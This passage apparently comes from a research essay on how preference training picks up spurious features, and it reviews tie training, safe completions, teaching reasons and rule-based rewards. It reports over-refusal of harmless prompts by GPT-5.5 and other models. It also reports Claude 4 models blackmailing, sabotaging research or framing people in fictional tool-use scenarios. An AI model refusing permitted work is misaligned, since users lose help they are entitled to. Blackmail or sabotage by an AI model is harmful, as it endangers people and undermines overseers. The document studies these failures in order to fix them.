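Neither longer training nor more data in the same proportions can improve these figures, because the figures describe the best possible fit. The format keeps some weight because it helps to predict the label when the model has misread the harm, and it stops being informative only at 50%.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a more general analysis for DPO. They divide the features of a reply into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which don't. The policy's score is a weighted sum of these features. For each comparison, $\Delta\phi$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\Delta\phi$ and $\Sigma$ the average of the products $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. As long as the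 differences in score stay small, DPO settles where the change in the weights, $\tilde\theta$, satisfies

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

A model can learn to put weight on a spurious feature in two ways. The first is mean bias, where preferred replies have more of the feature on average. If preferred replies tend to be longer, DPO starts rewarding length at the first step. The second is leakage, where differences in quality between preferred and rejected replies are correlated with differences in the spurious feature. This can happen even if both are equally long on average, for example if preferred replies are longer when the quality gap is large and shorter when it is small. If quality and length are the only features, the model would then learn to penalise length.

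Under the theorem, either condition "generically" leads to nonzero spurious weights, but the two effects can cancel. They cancel exactly in the two-feature model with perfectly legible harm, for any $p$ above zero, which is why enough contrast pairs and enough training suffice there. They also cancel, for small scores, when labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula using only causal features that the model can read. In a simulation with such labellers, Moya and colleagues saw the spurious weights overshoot and then drift down. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) therefore goes further than the theorem when it claims that such training makes a model respond to every feature that correlates with true value. The theorem applies best where the model reads the intended feature imperfectly or the labels partly follow something else,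 both of which are common with refusals.

A weight on a spurious feature does no damage while the correlation holds, but it causes loss if the correlation changes after release. Moya and colleagues split this loss into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which doesn't. They illustrated this with a small neural network that learned from comparisons in which spurious features correlated with quality. When they reversed the correlation, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 comparisons or 128,000.

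### Training on ties

The remedy Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ in spurious features, and to pick the "winner" of each at random. If the model's scores for the two replies differ by $m$, the average error on the tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Since the replies are equally good, the causal features contribute nothing to $m$, and training can reduce the gap only by shrinking the spurious weights. Random labels also ensure that the ties add no mean bias of their own.

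In the simplest case, where all spurious features vary equally and independently, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary comparisons in the data, $\lambda_0$ is how much the spurious features vary in those comparisons, and $\sigma^2$ is how much they vary in the ties. With 30% ties and equal variation, 70% of the weight remains. If the features vary five times as much in the ties, 32% remains. The proof also assumes a stability condition, which rules out ties that indirectly strengthen the push towards spurious features.

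The neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of its data. Moya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, tracked quality almost perfectly in training. These are the accuracies with and without 30% ties:

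| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ strongly in the irrelevant details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties whose irrelevant details still follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

In a separate set of runs, making only 10% of the data ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, about half the 22.3-point gain from making half of the data ties. But a model that ignored the irrelevant details would do about equally well on all three tests, and the best model here still scored 6 to 10 points lower on two of them than on the third. It also did better with a reversed correlation than with none, which the theory doesn't explain.

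In all these experiments, the spurious features belong to the options being compared. A feature of the request, such as the attack team's format, is the same for both replies, so a tie between two equally good answers wouldn't change its effect on refusals. To change that effect, a trainer would need a request in that format for which refusing and answering are equally acceptable, and would randomly label one of the two as preferred. In the two-feature model, such a request has $h = 0$, so the gap comes entirely from the format and training pushes it towards zero. Moya and colleagues didn't test this version. Its main difficulty is finding such requests, since a labeller influenced by the format will misjudge them.

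Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both replies the same score, so some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing ties from a pool of 2,000. The first estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, which requires computing gradients and the curvature of the training error. The second trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, then picks the ties whose two replies that model scores furthest apart.

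The method that needs fewer resources did about as well on a new version of the hotel task and better on a safety task. In the safety task, the safe reply was always preferred, and in training it usually contained more blue-diamond emojis than the unsafe reply. The test reversed this correlation. In the hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by score gap, 74.6% with 500 chosen at random, and 30.5% without ties. In the safety task, it was 68.4% with 500 ties chosen by score gap and 59.3% with 500 chosen at random. Using the full pool of ties in the safety task lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model stopped relying on the number of emojis, which did predict those labels.

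*Selective Tie Learning* also compared retraining from the start with continuing to train a finished model. With all 2,000 ties, retraining gave 95.3% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, and continued training gave 80.2%. The paper also measured how much scores changed when only the irrelevant details changed. Retraining lowered this measure from 27.4 to 0.5, but continued training raised it to 32.8 even though accuracy improved. Continued training was better only with small numbers of ties. A trainer who continues from a finished model should change only the shortcut in some test pairs and check that the scores stay the same, because better accuracy doesn't establish this.

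Both papers built their ties by changing features that the researchers already knew to be irrelevant. If the irrelevant feature is unknown, a trainer can still vary wording, length and layout broadly and hope to include it. Instead of labelling ties at random, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels them all in one direction, chosen to cancel the mean bias in the ordinary comparisons. This can remove more of that bias, but random labels are the safer default because one-directional labelling doesn't remove leakage and requires the style difference to be the same in the ties and the ordinary comparisons.

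### Giving the model a better action to choose

Contrast pairs and ties change what the model learns about choosing between the same actions, but a trainer can also change which actions are available. For example, some labellers want a full answer to a question about dangerous chemicals and others want a refusal, but many in both groups would accept an answer that explains the general principles without giving the recipe. In the earlier invented example, where labellers split 60/40, the cautious answer had the highest average value, but training picked the full answer.

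OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 and calls it safe completions. Earlier training had taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies the reply's helpfulness score by its safety score. For example, a full answer to a request with unclear intent might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1.0, and a general answer 0.7 and 0.9. Their rewards would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.63, so the model can get most of the reward without guessing the user's intent.

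OpenAI reported that the method made models safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that it also made them more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe. The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, because those models differ in many ways, while the experiment compared the two kinds of training directly. OpenAI's later models still refuse some requests outright. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of RefusalBench's harmless prompts, although a separate filter may have caused some of those refusals.

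Safe completions make a wrong guess about the context less serious, but they don't stop the model from relying on shortcuts. A model that once refused every request containing the word "kill" might now give vague answers to all of them, and a test that only counts refusals would not detect this. The crossed test must therefore compare how helpful and detailed the replies are in every combination of features.

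### Teaching the reason for the rule

A label records which action was right but not why. A reply that also explains the decision gives the model more information about the intended feature, because predicting a sentence about who would get hurt takes more than a shortcut that predicts "refuse". This fits Kim and Kim's finding that models trained on reasons without a stock refusal refused fewer harmless requests.

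*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a more serious failure. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios where this would serve the model's goal. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools, whereas the scenarios had the models act through tools. The researchers concluded that the training did not adequately cover such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from internet text about how AIs behave.

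They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged the rate of misconduct over the three kinds of scenario. A token is a word or part of a word:

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it behaves well and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
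| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get replies that discussed values, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while the model was writing and removed them before training. The 15% and 3% results both come from examples in which the model behaves well, so something besides the action must explain the difference. The reasons given in the replies may not fully explain it, because the added instructions could have improved the replies in other ways.

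The advice data are the most interesting because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Claude wrote each conversation based on a section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, then rewrote the reply to fit that section better. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%. So conversations about ethics did little by themselves, and most of the reduction in misconduct came from the quality of the replies.

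Training on scenarios like the test lowered misconduct on the test but, unlike training on the advice data, didn't improve the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

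Two other changes also improved behaviour in the scenarios. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. Misconduct also fell substantially when the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary harmlessness chats and varied the system prompts, even though the tools were useless for the requests. This works much like a contrast pair, since it breaks the link between safety training and inputs without tools. In a related project, Anthropic reports that teaching a model the content of its specification before alignment training improves how it generalises from that training.

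Explaining the reasons looks worth the effort, but a developer can't assume it will work equally well on another model or in every context. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and report the methods that worked best after trying many versions of the data.

### Written rules in grading and reasoning

Developers can also write down the intended rule and have a model apply it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, breaks a policy into short statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply lectures the user". A language model judges whether each statement is true, and the reward combines the results. This method scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. All the labels follow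 the same instructions, and developers can change the policy by editing text instead of collecting labels again.

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its reasoning models in December 2024, the model itself learns the policy and reasons about the relevant parts before it replies. The trainers include the policy in the prompt when they generate examples and remove it before training the model on them, so the model has to recall it.

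Other methods have since adopted written rules. Safe-completion training scores safety against a written policy, and Kutasov and colleagues use the constitution to rewrite replies. But the grader is also a model and can have its own shortcuts, like the judges that rated harmful text as harmless because of an added refusal phrase. A model's written reasoning also doesn't prove what caused its decision. For example, the chatbot therapist described earlier nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

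### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The right remedy depends on why the model learned the wrong feature, and each one can create a new problem. The last column lists the test to run before and after the change:

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Cost | Typical side effect | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels contradict a settled rule | Relabel them | Low, once someone has read the pairs | Replaces users' judgment with the developer's | Accuracy on the affected topic and on all others |
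| The deciding context is missing from the input | Record it and show it to the model | Low during collection, high afterwards | The model can target groups that reward bad replies | Same request with each value of the context |
| A shortcut fits every label | Contrast pairs | Writing and checking pairs, longer training | The writer's style becomes a new shortcut | Crossed test on new tasks |
| A feature that shouldn't matter keeps some weight | Ties with random labels | Finding equally good replies, usually retraining | Lower accuracy on data like the training set | Change only that feature and compare scores |
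| Harmless content triggers refusals | Matched harmless requests | A few hundred close rewrites | More harmful requests get answers | Harmless lookalikes and harmful requests together |
| A dataset's style triggers a behaviour | The same style with the correct behaviour | New examples for each dataset | Some of the wanted behaviour may weaken | Unrelated requests in that style |
| Bad behaviour runs through useful data | Inoculation prompting | Very low | Similar prompts can bring the behaviour back | The instruction, its opposite and ordinary system prompts |
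| Neither refusing nor answering fully is right | Reward safe partial answers | A new policy and new graders | Vague replies to harmless requests | Helpfulness and detail as well as refusals |
| Good conduct stops outside the training contexts | Explain the reasons and vary the contexts | Careful writing and rewriting | The model may learn to recite the reasons without acting on them | Audits unlike any of the training data |
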